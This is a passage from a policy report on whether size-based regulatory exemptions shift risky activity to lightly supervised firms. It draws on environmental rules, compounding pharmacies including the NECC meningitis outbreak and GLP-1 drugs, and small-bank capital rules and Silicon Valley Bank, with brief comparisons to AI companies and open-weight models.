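Alberini and Austin measured harm more directly, using reports of toxic spills in each American state from 1987 to 1995. During that period, the number of states with strict liability, which makes polluters pay even if they weren't careless, rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills are more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison of states is misleading. Once the economists allowed for this, strict liability appeared to make spills less serious. They also found signs that large firms were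 passing risky processes to small ones, and considered the practice widespread. But the data are totals for whole states, so they can't show a particular process moving from one firm to another.

The abstract of another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily growing in number. If so, hazardous work can move to existing small firms, and counting new firms won't reveal the move.

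### Clusters below a threshold

Researchers can look for avoidance of a size threshold by counting the firms of each size. Normally the number changes smoothly, so there are almost as many firms with 51 workers as with 49. If there are many more firms just below a legal threshold than just above it, a pattern called bunching, this suggests that some firms are avoiding the rule. The evidence is stronger if the bunching was absent before the rule and the drop at the threshold is larger than chance would produce.

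American livestock farms are a well-studied case. In 2003, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its rules on how large livestock farms handle manure. Sneeringer and Key (2010), in *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*, studied how farms responded to the rules' size threshold. According to The Pig Site's *Strict Rules Limit Farm Size* (2012), farms were growing because large ones have lower costs per animal, so more of them would cross the threshold over time unless they limited their growth.

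Before the new rules, the number of farms varied smoothly around the threshold of 2,500 animals. By 2007, it dropped sharply at the threshold. An estimated 8% of the farms near the threshold that might have faced the rules had avoided them by staying just below it, and up to 23% had in some states. According to *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), the published version of the research, most of the avoidance came from new farms that started just below the threshold rather than existing farms that shrank.

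This is good evidence that the threshold affected farmers' decisions, but it is about farm size rather than pollution. A farmer who keeps 2,400 pigs instead of 3,000 has less manure to dispose of but faces weaker rules for disposing of it. Whether water pollution increases depends on which effect is larger and whether someone else raises the other 600 pigs.

Chen, Lade and colleagues measured pollution by matching the regulatory records of Iowa hog farms with readings from water monitors downstream. *Sized-based Regulation and Environmental Quality* (2024) studied the largest farms, which were the targets of the 2003 rules. The published version, *Size-based regulation and water quality* (2025), found that the rules reduced ammonia levels downstream of those farms by 6–8 percentage points. Full regulation therefore seems to have had some benefit, and exempt farms may be missing out on a similar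 improvement. This supports the idea that the exemption leaves a gap, but it doesn't show whether pigs moved from large farms to small ones.

Since 2013, California's carbon market has required firms to pay for their emissions if they emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year (or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases). Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, analysed the emissions that facilities reported from 2008 to 2021. On average, four in ten firms were below the threshold, but they produced only about 1% of the emissions. The share of firms below the threshold rose by more than ten percentage points in 2012, as the scheme was starting, and reached 50% in 2020, when those firms produced 1.5% of emissions.

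Oumarou compares the distribution of firms in 2011 and 2013 and finds a cluster just below the threshold in 2013. The cluster disappears when the comparison includes only firms that already existed in 2011, so new firms were mainly responsible for it, as was the case with livestock farms. The statistical evidence is patchy, because in a formal test the drop at the threshold is significant in 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2021 but not in 2013, when the cluster appears on the graph.

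California's emissions threshold limits how much harm the exemption can do. If exempt firms produce 1.5% of emissions, making them pay can't cut the total by more than about 1.5%, even if they all stayed small to avoid paying. A threshold based on headcount doesn't limit the harm in this way.

Oumarou also uses a simulated economy to estimate what would happen if California abolished the exemption but kept total emissions the same. The estimated gain in productivity is 0.2% in the abstract but 0.02% in the results section. Neither figure is very reliable, because the simulation doesn't resemble California closely. The largest fifth of emitters produce 44% of emissions in the simulation but 92% in the real data.

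Outside environmental law, Kaplow cites Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), who found that some American companies stayed small to avoid the stricter reporting rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A later study by Holder, Karim and Robin (2013), which Kaplow also cites, comes closer to measuring harm. It found that the exempt companies' financial reporting was worse than that of companies only moderately above the threshold. The GAO's figures on corrected accounts look more reassuring, but they may miss errors that nobody found because the company had no outside check.

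Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied how French labour rules that begin to apply at 50 employees distort firm size and productivity. An economy loses output if its best firms stop growing at 49 workers, but that loss does not show that workers in smaller firms are less safe.

A test for bunching can also miss migration completely. If customers move from a firm with 20,000 staff to one with 20, neither firm is near a 50-person threshold, so no cluster appears just below it.

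### New plants under air-quality rules

*Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries* (Becker and Henderson, 1997) examines American rules against ozone, a main ingredient of smog. Since 1978, the federal government has classified each county every year as meeting or failing the national ozone standard. In failing counties, new plants must install the cleanest equipment available, whatever it costs. But inspectors concentrated on big plants and visited small ones once or twice a decade, if at all. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, 20% of plants making industrial organic chemicals had at least one inspection, compared with 2.4% of the much smaller plants making plastics.

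The economists used census records from 1963 to 1992 for four polluting industries: organic chemicals, metal containers, plastics and wood furniture. They compared how many plants opened in a county before and after it came under the stricter rules, using other counties as a control. The stricter rules reduced openings by 26–45%, depending on the industry. In most of the industries, openings by multi-plant companies, which tend to be large, fell about five years earlier than openings by single-plant companies.

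Some production also appears to have shifted to single-plant firms, but the evidence for this is weaker. In metal containers, larger companies opened 106 plants between 1967 and 1972 but only 45 between 1987 and 1992. Single-plant firms opened 71 in the first period and 72 in the second, so their share of new plants rose from 40% to about 60% because larger companies opened fewer. After adjusting for local conditions, Becker and Henderson estimate that openings by single-plant firms did rise, by 50–65%. But they admit that these estimates rely on changes over time, which could have had causes other than regulation.

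In organic chemicals, the shift didn't last. Single-plant firms opened 176 plants in 1977–82, up from 111 in 1967–72, perhaps because small firms were testing how much regulation they could escape. Only 60 of those 176 were still operating in 1987, and by 1992 the larger companies' share of all plants was about the same as in 1972.

The rules didn't generally make firms build smaller plants either. In every industry except metal containers, new plants in the strictly regulated counties were larger than those elsewhere, with 22–68% more sales. Becker and Henderson suggest that companies built everything at once to avoid renegotiating with regulators each time they expanded.

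None of these figures measures air pollution. In their published abstract, Becker and Henderson write that the shift to small new plants and the lighter rules for old plants both contributed to environmental damage. But polluters also moved to cleaner and less crowded counties, where their fumes reached fewer people. The 1997 paper notes that spreading pollution more thinly might be beneficial, and doesn't estimate the overall effect on health or welfare.

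## Drug regulation and the exemption for compounding pharmacies

A small company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States or the EU must meet the same standard of evidence as a large one. Regulators charge it less and give it more advice, but it still has to show that the drug is safe and effective. A pharmacy that mixes medicines for individual patients doesn't have to show this. Congress wrote that exemption with small local pharmacies in mind, but some of the firms that use it now ship drugs nationwide.

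### Relief for small drug companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug only if its maker proves it safe and provides "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. The legal standard doesn't depend on the maker's size, but the application fee can. According to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, an application with clinical data cost $4,682,003 in fiscal year 2026. The agency waives the fee for the first application from a business with fewer than 500 employees, as FDA's *I own a small pharmaceutical business* explains. It counts affiliates' employees too, so a large company can't get the waiver by applying through a small subsidiary.

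The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews drugs for the EU, has had an office for small and medium-sized companies since 2005. The office answers their questions about procedure and helps them plan their applications. EMA had 1,896 of these companies on its register at the end of 2024. The agency translates their product information into every EU language for free. They also pay 90% less for an inspection after approval, according to EMA's *Financial advantages of SME status*, but the discount doesn't make an inspection less likely.

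Regulators accept smaller trials for some drugs, mainly those for rare diseases, because there are few patients to enrol. This concession depends on the disease, so a multinational gets it on the same terms as a start-up. For most drugs, trials cost far more than the application fee, so waiving the fee for small companies removes only a small part of their costs. A small company that can't pay for trials has to find investors or license its drug to a bigger firm.

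### What the law excuses

Compounding means combining or altering ingredients to make a medicine for a particular patient. A pharmacist might turn a tablet into a liquid for a child who can't swallow it, or leave out a dye that causes an allergy. In Bradford's formula, such a medicine is a product with one user. Nobody could run a clinical tral of a medicine for one patient, and even if someone could, the trial would cost far more than any harm it prevented.

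The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has two exemptions for compounded drugs. Section 503A, from 1997, covers ordinary pharmacies and doctors. Section 503B, from 2013, covers "outsourcing facilities", which make compounded drugs in bulk. FDA's *List of Bulk Drug Substances for Which There Is a Clinical Need* (2026) sets out most of the differences between the two.

| | Drug manufacturer | 503A pharmacy | 503B outsourcing facility |
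|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval before sale | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Federal manufacturing standards | Apply | Don't apply | Apply |
| Main inspector | FDA | State pharmacy board | FDA |
| Prescription for a named patient | Not needed to supply hospitals | Required | Not needed to supply hospitals |
| Duty to report side effects to the FDA | Yes | No | Yes |

The manufacturing standards matter most for injections, which bypass many of the body's defences. A factory must prove that its process reliably produces sterile drugs, but a 503A pharmacy follows its state's rules on sterile work. Some states inspect better than others.

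Lighter rules made sense when volumes were small. A pharmacist who spoils one prescription harms one patient, and a state inspector can monitor a shop that serves its own town. But Congress set no limit on how many prescriptions a 503A pharmacy may fill. It relied on conditions that a small pharmacy would normally meet. Each drug must be for an identified patient, a condition that a pharmacy with 100,000 individual prescriptions can meet as well as one with ten. The pharmacy may not copy commercially available drugs "regularly or in inordinate amounts". It may also send no more than 5% of its prescriptions out of state unless the state has an agreement with the FDA, though the agency delayed enforcing that limit for years.

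### The New England Compounding Center

The New England Compounding Center (NECC) opened in Massachusetts in 1998 with a state pharmacy licence. By 2012, it was shipping injectable drugs to hospitals and clinics across the country. It should have had a prescription for every patient, but it often sold in bulk. Federal prosecutors later said some orders listed celebrities and fictional characters as patients.

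Regulators had known of problems for a decade. In 2002, federal and state inspectors visited NECC after patients fell ill following steroid injections. The FDA let the state take the lead, and in 2006 the Massachusetts pharmacy board settled with NECC for a suspended one-year probation. That December, the FDA warned NECC that it was copying approved drugs and had reportedly told doctors' offices that they could put a staff member's name on a prescription. NECC disputed the FDA's authority, and the FDA took no enforcement action. In July 2012, Colorado's regulator complained to Massachusetts that NECC was supplying hospitals without patient prescriptions. The Massachusetts board hadn't acted on the complaint when the outbreak began.

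On 18 September 2012, doctors at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee diagnosed fungal meningitis in an otherwise healthy patient who had received a steroid injection for back pain. By the end of the month, investigators at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had traced the infections to NECC's vials of the steroid, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group. Within a month of the first diagnosis, there were 137 cases in ten states and 12 deaths. A year later, CDC (2013) counted 751 infections and 64 deaths among patients injected with steroid from three contaminated lots. The CDC later raised the number of infections to 753. One of the two added patients developed meningitis 26 months after the injection.

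Health officials notified more than 13,500 people who might have been exposed, and about one in 18 of them became a recorded case. The CDC estimated that the recall and the rapid advice to doctors prevented 124 deaths, according to Infection Control Today's *Public Health Response May Have Prevented Hundreds of Illnesses* (2015).

The FDA and the states disagreed over who should have stopped NECC. Margaret Hamburg, then FDA commissioner, told Congress that the agency's powers over compounding were unclear. The Supreme Court had struck down section 503A's limits on advertising in 2002, and appeals courts disagreed about whether the rest of the section was still valid. Critics in Congress replied that the FDA had inspected and threatened NECC under the same laws. Massachusetts dismissed the director of its pharmacy board over the Colorado complaint.

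NECC was breaking the conditions of its exemption, so both regulators could have acted on what they knew. The gap was largely in supervision, but the exemption made it harder to see because it let a national supplier of injections operate without the routine FDA inspections a manufacturer would have faced.

Liability claims and prosecutions came only after the harm. NECC filed for bankruptcy three months after the first diagnosis and could not pay claims on this scale. In 2014, federal agents arrested its supervising pharmacist at Boston's airport as he prepared to fly to Hong Kong, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *DOJ Announces NECC Pharmacist's Arrest* (2014). Juries later convicted him and NECC's head of racketeering and fraud.

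### A voluntary tier

Congress responded with the Drug Quality and Security Act of 2013. The Act removed the advertising limits from section 503A, which settled doubts about whether the rest of the section was still valid. It also added section 503B, which created a category called outsourcing facilities. A pharmacy that registers as one accepts federal manufacturing standards and FDA inspections. In return, it can sell hospitals drugs to keep in stock, without prescriptions for individual patients.

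Registration under section 503B is voluntary, but a pharmacy that doesn't register must meet the conditions of section 503A. A pharmacy that meets the conditions of neither section is selling unapproved drugs illegally, as NECC was. In Kaplow's model, voluntary regulation works because a firm that declines it pays a tax equal to the harm it does. A pharmacy that stays out of the 503B tier pays no such tax, so the system depends on someone checking whether it still qualifies under 503A.

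The new law didn't end the argument about whether the FDA or the states should check compounding pharmacies. An article on the legal news site JD Supra quotes a statement in the congressional record that the Act doesn't let the FDA "usurp the rights of States".

The FDA's list of outsourcing facilities has generally had fewer than 100 names, while several thousand pharmacies do some compounding. Most pharmacies don't want to supply hospitals in bulk, so the gap alone isn't alarming. But the list can't show how many high-volume pharmacies didn't register, because 503A pharmacies don't report their output to the FDA.

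FDA inspectors visited Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder in Houston, in November 2015 and found drugs that failed to meet the conditions of section 503A (FDA, 2017). Eight months later, Empower registered an outsourcing facility, according to a warning letter the FDA later sent that facility, *Empower Clinic Services, LLC dba Empower Pharma* (2025). The timing suggests that inspections can push a firm into the stricter tier, though a wish to supply hospitals would also explain the registration. Empower kept its 503A pharmacy, so it now operates in both tiers.

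FDA inspections can catch problems early, though they don't guarantee sterile drugs. On 19 September 2025, inspectors gave ProRx, an outsourcing facility, a list of its failings. By 15 October, the company was recalling weight-loss injections because it couldn't be sure they were sterile (FDA, 2026). In the NECC case, by contrast, patients were already ill when the recall began.

### How shortages opened the market for weight-loss drugs

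The drugs semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound) imitate gut hormones that reduce appetite. Doctors call them GLP-1 drugs, after one of those hormones. Demand exceeded supply, and the FDA put Wegovy on its shortage list in March 2022, Ozempic that August and tirzepatide in December.

When a drug is on the FDA's shortage list, outsourcing facilities may make it from bulk ingredients, and the FDA doesn't treat a pharmacy's version as a copy of a commercially available product. Compounders could therefore sell versions of two patented blockbuster drugs, and telehealth companies brought them customers. A typical telehealth company puts a questionnaire online, pays a network of doctors to write prescriptions and has a pharmacy post the drug to the patient.

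Medvi, the two-employee company mentioned earlier, shows how few people such a business needs. Other firms supplied the doctors and made the drugs. *FDA logs more than 1,700 adverse event reports involving compounded semaglutide* (Buntz, 2026) puts Medvi's 2025 sales at $401 million. In a warning letter dated February 2026, the FDA alleged that Medvi's branding obscured who made its products. The company said the letter was meant for an affiliate.

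Buntz reports that revenue at Empower, a compounding pharmacy, rose from $119 million in 2022 to $377 million in 2024. GLP-1 weight-loss drugs provided 66% of its sales in the first ten months of 2024. If that share held all year, its other products brought in about $128 million, close to the company's total revenue in 2022, so the GLP-1 drugs account for almost all the growth.

The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. A trade association of outsourcing facilities sued over both decisions, arguing that the agency had moved too fast. A federal judge in Texas refused to let its members keep compounding the drugs during the lawsuits. The FDA's last grace period ended on 22 May 2025.

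People kept using compounded GLP-1 drugs after the shortage ended. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, estimated in January 2026 that as many as 1.5 million Americans were still taking them. The company has an interest in the figure, but *Compounders maintain a firm grip on the GLP-1 market* (Bilodeau, 2026) also reports that nearly one in five patients were still taking the cheaper compounded versions that July.

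### What is known about the harm

The FDA collects reports of illness after people take compounded GLP-1 drugs. The running totals below come from the FDA, Pharmaceutical Technology and the UIC Drug Information Group's *What Are the Safety Concerns Regarding Compounded GLP-1 Receptor Agonists?*

| Reports received up to | Compounded semaglutide | Compounded tirzepatide |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2024 | 288 | 108 |
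| 30 April 2025 | 520 | 480 |
| 31 May 2026 | 990 | More than 730 |

We can't tell from these numbers whether compounded drugs are more dangerous than approved ones. The drug named in a report may not have caused the illness, and many reports describe side effects that the approved versions also have. The FDA also expects the totals to be too low, because 503A pharmacies don't have to report. Nobody knows the number of doses, so a rise in reports may only reflect a rise in use.

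Dosing errors are a clearer danger. Approved pens deliver a set dose, but many compounded drugs come in a vial, and the patient draws up a number of "units" with a syringe. A unit measures volume, so the dose also depends on the concentration, which can vary even between products from one compounder, according to the UIC group. Ten units on a standard insulin syringe is 0.1 ml, which contains 0.25 mg of semaglutide if the vial holds 2.5 mg per ml, but 0.5 mg if it holds 5 mg per ml. Some patients have taken ten times the intended dose, and some have needed hospital treatment. Errors happen with approved drugs too. American poison centres handled 22,966 cases involving GLP-1 drugs from 2019 to 2025, and Buntz reports that most were accidental errors with approved products.

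Regulators also worry about sterility. In October 2026, another compounder recalled its tirzepatide (Gardner, 2026, *GLP-1 compounder issues recall for copycat Zepbound*). So far, the weight-loss drugs haven't caused a known outbreak like NECC's.

### The crackdown, and a new exemption

The FDA first targeted advertising, sending more than 55 warning letters in a single day in September 2025, followed by 30 in February 2026 and 25 in June. The law firm Venable notes in *FDA’s Latest GLP 1 Crackdown* (2026) that in the February letters, the FDA objected to misleading marketing but did not decide whether the drugs were illegal copies. According to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026), some recipients of the June letters had advertised that their drugs came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy".

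In September 2026, the FDA told Empower's 503A pharmacy that it was making copies in "inordinate amounts", CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reports. Empower had added vitamins to its versions. A pharmacy may change an approved drug if the prescriber decides that the change makes a significant difference to a particular patient. According to the Taiwanese news report *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026), the FDA found the same justification repeated across many prescriptions and none on others. It considered Empower's huge output a sign that the claimed differences were a pretext, and it objected to telehealth menus that steer doctors towards a preset choice.

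The agency also criticised Empower's sterility tests. One uses smoke to trace how air moves around the drugs, but Empower hadn't run it under realistic working conditions. In another, staff fill vials with a liquid that microbes grow in, to see whether any get in. Empower's version didn't reproduce the hardest production runs.

Drug companies have gone to court more often than the FDA. By August 2026, Novo Nordisk had filed 132 lawsuits in 40 states and won 44 permanent injunctions, Buntz reports. In February, it sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers for patent infringement. Hims & Hers had tried to sell a compounded version of the Wegovy pill but backed down under legal threats, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*. Patent suits can shut down a supplier without making the drugs still on sale any safer.

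In April 2026, the FDA proposed keeping semaglutide, tirzepatide and liraglutide off the list of bulk ingredients that outsourcing facilities may use. The Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding's *FDA moves to exclude three GLP-1s from 503B compounding* stresses that the proposal doesn't affect 503A pharmacies. It would therefore restrict the facilities that FDA inspectors visit regularly, but not the pharmacies they seldom visit.

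A bill in Congress, the SAFE Drugs Act, would bar a 503A pharmacy from making what is essentially a copy of a drug more than 20 times a month, unless a prescriber orders a meaningful change for the patient. The cap would write into law the old assumption that these pharmacies work in small volumes. Two pharmacy trade groups oppose it, and the bill was still in committee in August.

The government has also loosened the rules for certain peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Under HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026), a policy from October 2026, the health department won't act against 503A pharmacies that compound them. The policy covers six peptides, none with FDA approval, according to *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* (Lupkin, 2026). The department wants to improve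 access and may revisit the policy if safety problems emerge. But it has chosen the tier of pharmacies with no duty to report side effects, so problems may emerge slowly.

### The case for compounding

Some patients can't use any approved version of a drug, for example because they are allergic to an inactive ingredient or need a dose that no manufacturer sells (Pharmacy Times, 2026). The FDA accepts this as a reason for compounding. It fits the original exemption well because such patients are fairly few and their needs differ.

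Compounders also supplied patients during the GLP-1 shortages, when the alternative was often no drug at all. That is a good argument for a temporary exemption, but it doesn't show that suppliers needed to be exempt from manufacturing standards, since outsourcing facilities could compound the drugs while following those standards. Restricting the shortage exemption to those facilities might have meant fewer but safer doses.

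The market for compounded weight-loss drugs has survived because of the argument that they cost less. Semuels (2026), in *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?*, describes a 72-year-old woman who pays $250 a month for compounded tirzepatide instead of $399 for the brand-name drug. Her own doctor had refused to prescribe a GLP-1 drug, but a telehealth site prescribed one after a short questionnaire. Supporters see such cases as better access to treatment, while critics quoted by Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’*, worry about safety. The FDA doesn't count a lower price as a clinical need. Compounded drugs are cheaper partly because compounders skip safety work and partly because they didn't pay for the research behind the drug. But the benefit may be large for a patient who can't afford the brand-name drug and can't wait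 for a cheaper one.

### Which premises hold

The NECC case is strong evidence for the first two premises of the migration argument, that duties or scrutiny in the lower tier fall short of the danger and that actors there can cause serious harm. One weakly supervised pharmacy infected more than 700 people. The case is much weaker evidence for the third premise. NECC grew inside the lower tier, and avoiding a manufacturer's costs presumably helped, but no study compares its growth with how it would have grown under stricter rules. Hospitals also had other reasons to buy from compounders, such as drug shortages.

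The weight-loss drugs are better evidence for the third premise. The market for compounded versions grew after the exemption opened, and Empower's accounts show this growth at one firm. While manufacturers were selling everything they could make, compounders mostly added to supply, so the lower tier grew more through new sales than by taking sales from manufacturers. Patients who stayed with compounded drugs after the shortages ended are closer to an example of migration. But many of them were attracted by the lower price, and lighter safety duties explain only part of the price gap. Separating the causes would require a comparison with a similar drug that was never in shortage.

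The fourth premise, that no other rule catches the activity, is only partly true. State boards and FDA inspectors also police compounders, and patent holders can sue them, though these checks often come late. For GLP-1 drugs, it is unknown whether the exemption has raised total harm, because nobody has weighed the injuries against the health gains of patients who would otherwise have gone untreated. A stricter rule for pharmacies could also send some patients to worse sources that follow no rules at all. The FDA has warned sellers who label these drugs "for research purposes" but ship them to consumers with dosing instructions.

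Neither case is really about small firms. Empower used an exemption designed for small local pharmacies while earning hundreds of millions of dollars. Requiring a prescription for each patient was supposed to keep volumes low, but it stopped working once telehealth companies could produce prescriptions by the thousand.

### Where software differs

A compounder that wants to sell ten times as much needs more ingredients, clean rooms and couriers. This growth costs money and leaves evidence, such as the production volumes that the FDA held against Empower. A software company can serve ten times as many customers by renting more computing power, and if it publishes an open-weight model, it may never learn how many people run the model. A limit on output would be harder to enforce on such a company than the SAFE Drugs Act's limit of 20 copies a month would be on a compounder.

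Another difference is that a contaminated drug usually injures the patient, who wants a safe product even if she can't judge its quality. A criminal who buys the security agent from the earlier example wants a seller that asks no questions, and the victim is somebody else. Weak checks may therefore attract dangerous customers to an AI company more strongly than poor sterility attracts patients to a pharmacy, and we can't use drug sales to estimate how strong that attraction is.

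The number of vials in a bad batch also limits the harm it can do. Health officials could recall the unused vials from NECC's three lots and telephone the patients. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can do better by withdrawing it from every customer within minutes. But if the model is open-weight, people will already have copies, and the company can't recall them all.

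## Bank regulation and the Basel approach to small banks

A compounding pharmacy doesn't have to run drug trials or meet factory standards, and no stricter duty takes their place. Bank regulators, by contrast, often let a small bank ignore a complicated rule only if it meets a simpler and tougher one. Two other developments in American banking are also relevant: a large bank failed within two days of a run after Congress and its regulator had relaxed the rules for banks of its size, and much of the country's mortgage lending moved to firms that aren't banks.

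### Capital, leverage and liquidity

A bank funds its loans partly with deposits and partly with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. If borrowers don't repay, the shareholders lose first. A bank with €100 million of assets and €6 million of capital can lose €6 million before it owes more than it has.

Regulators set minimum capital in two ways. A risk-based requirement counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. Suppose the bank holds €40 million of government bonds with a risk weight of 0% and €60 million of business loans with a weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are €60 million, so its €6 million of capital gives a capital ratio of 10%. The leverage ratio is capital divided by the full €100 million of unweighted assets, or 6%. In Basel III, the current set of international standards, the leverage ratio is a backstop to the risk-based rules, according to *On the comparison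 of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*. It offers some protection if the weights are wrong.

A bank can also fail because it runs out of cash. The liquidity coverage ratio compares the assets it could sell quickly with the net withdrawals it would face in 30 days of stress. A bank that would face €20 million in net withdrawals needs at least €20 million of such assets, a ratio of 100%. The net stable funding ratio covers a one-year period and limits how far a bank can finance long-term loans with money that depositors or lenders may soon withdraw. Regulators also use stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined crisis.

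### Which standards apply to every bank

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members are central banks and bank regulators, sets core principles for all banks in all countries. Every bank must have prudent ways to identify, measure and control its risks, and every supervisor must monitor those risks. The detailed standards, including the ratios above, are minimum requirements for internationally active banks, and countries may adapt them for other banks.

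The Committee's advice on adapting its standards is voluntary, and countries aren't graded on whether they follow it. The Committee asks for simpler rules to be more conservative, and it cautions that rules suited to a country where every bank is small may not suit small banks in a more complex market. It also asks supervisors to keep some discretion, because a rule that sorts banks into classes will fit most of them but not all. That discretion is partly meant to prevent regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging business to take advantage of differences between rules. The Committee therefore takes the third premise of the migration argument seriously enough to plan for it.

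### What small banks give up in exchange

In *Simple, resilient and proportional*, Beissinger, Coelho and Zamil (2026) compare the rules for small banks in six jurisdictions and judge each regime by whether it is "conservative yet simple". They work with the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that helps supervisors apply the standards.

| Jurisdiction | Relief for eligible small banks | What stays or gets stricter |
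|---|---|---|
| United States | No risk-based capital ratios | A leverage ratio above the Basel minimum |
| Switzerland | No risk-based capital ratios | A leverage ratio above the Basel minimum, with its own method of calculation |
| China | No capital buffers and no capital requirement for market risk | A higher minimum for core capital |
| United Kingdom, from 1 January 2027 | One capital buffer instead of several, and simpler market-risk sums for banks that trade little | Risk-based capital ratios |
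| European Union | Shorter reports and public disclosures | Broadly the same capital, leverage and liquidity requirements as for large banks |
| Brazil | Shorter public disclosures and a few simpler capital rules | Most reporting to supervisors |

The regimes differ more on liquidity. Some jurisdictions apply both ratios to small banks, others apply only one or a simplified version, and two of the six have no numerical liquidity requirement for small banks.

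A higher leverage ratio doesn't necessarily mean stricter rules for every bank. In the United States, a bank with less than $10 billion in assets can choose the community bank leverage ratio, which has been 9% since 2022. In November 2025, regulators proposed lowering it to 8%. Both figures are well above the Basel minimum of 3%, but a small bank that chooses this ratio is exempt from the risk-based rules, so it is fairer to compare the ratio with those rules. For the kind of capital that the leverage ratio counts, Basel's risk-based minimum and standard buffer add up to 8.5% of risk-weighted assets.

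| Bank with $100 million of assets | Capital under the risk-based rule | At a 9% leverage ratio | At an 8% leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half government bonds, half business loans | $4.25 million | $9 million | $8 million |
| All business loans | $8.5 million | $9 million | $8 million |

At 9%, the simple rule requires more capital from both banks. At 8%, it still requires nearly twice as much from the cautious bank but slightly less from the risky one. A leverage ratio also gives the cautious bank a reason to take more risk, because it can swap its bonds for risky loans without raising more capital. Regulators can preserve the bargain by setting the ratio high enough or keeping risky banks out of the regime.

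### Who qualifies

All six jurisdictions use a size limit. *Simplification of regulations for small banks* (2026), a paper from the Polish cooperative banks' association (KZBS), lists limits of $10 billion in the United States, 15 billion francs in Switzerland and £20 billion in the United Kingdom. The EU's limit for a "small and non-complex" bank is €5 billion, so the British regime admits banks more than four times as large. The association wants more relief in the EU. It argues that the Basel rules take more effort for small banks to follow than for large ones, without making small banks any safer.

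Size is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a bank does with its money. Beissinger and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators also consider a bank's complexity and risk profile. A regulator can judge complexity by how much the bank trades in financial markets or lends abroad, and risk profile by the supervisor's latest assessment or by whether the bank meets minimum levels of capital and liquidity. An American bank can't choose the community bank leverage ratio if its trading assets and liabilities exceed 5% of its total assets, however small it is.

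Regulators can also tie each exemption to the risk it concerns. In the study's example, a bank is exempt from capital requirements for market risk only while its trading stays below a limit. If it begins to trade heavily, it loses that exemption but keeps the others. This makes the rules more proportionate to risk than a single size limit would, because being small doesn't exempt a bank from the rules on large risks it takes.

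Without transitional rules, a bank near the size limit could move in and out of the lighter rules every year, so most regulators give growing banks time to adjust. A long transition can leave a fast-growing bank under rules meant for its former size, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the relaxation of 2018

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was America's 16th-largest commercial bank, with about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. It was small only in comparison with the largest banks, which were in a higher regulatory tier.

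After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, it raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to banks above $100 billion. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, favoured the 2018 change, and almost 400 financial institutions lobbied for it, according to testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2023).

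The Fed put the law into effect with its "tailoring rule" of 2019, which sorted large banks into four categories. SVB entered the lowest, Category IV, after its average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021. The Fed's April 2023 review of the failure compares the rules SVB faced with those it would have faced without the changes.

| Requirement | Under the earlier rules | When SVB failed |
|---|---|---|
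| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full version | None; a 70% version due in late 2023 |
| Counting paper losses on bonds available for sale as a loss of capital | Compulsory | Optional |
| Stress test by the Fed | Every year from 2020 | First test due in 2024 |
| Stress test by the bank itself | Twice a year | None since 2018 |
| Internal liquidity stress test | Monthly | Quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 |
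| Plan for winding up the holding company | From 2019 | None |

*The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*, by bankregblog, explains that the full liquidity ratio once applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure, while other banks with assets above $50 billion had an easier version. SVB crossed the foreign-exposure line in 2020, so the full ratio would have applied to it under the old rules if it had behaved as it did. The Fed concedes that SVB might have kept its foreign business smaller under those rules to stay below the line.

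In July 2018, the Fed also raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. By the Fed's own account, this delayed tougher scrutiny of SVB by at least three years.

### How the bank failed

SVB's customers were mainly technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. When venture capital boomed, start-ups deposited the money they had raised. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that the bank's assets grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the industry. Deposit insurance covers only the first $250,000 of a customer's money. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, while the average for comparable banks was 41%.

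SVB put much of the money into long-term, government-backed mortgage bonds. These bonds carry little risk of default, but their price falls when interest rates rise, because buyers can get a better return elsewhere. Russo (2023), in *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, gives the example of a ten-year government bond that pays 1% a year. If the market rate rises to 4%, the bond is worth 75.5 cents on the dollar.

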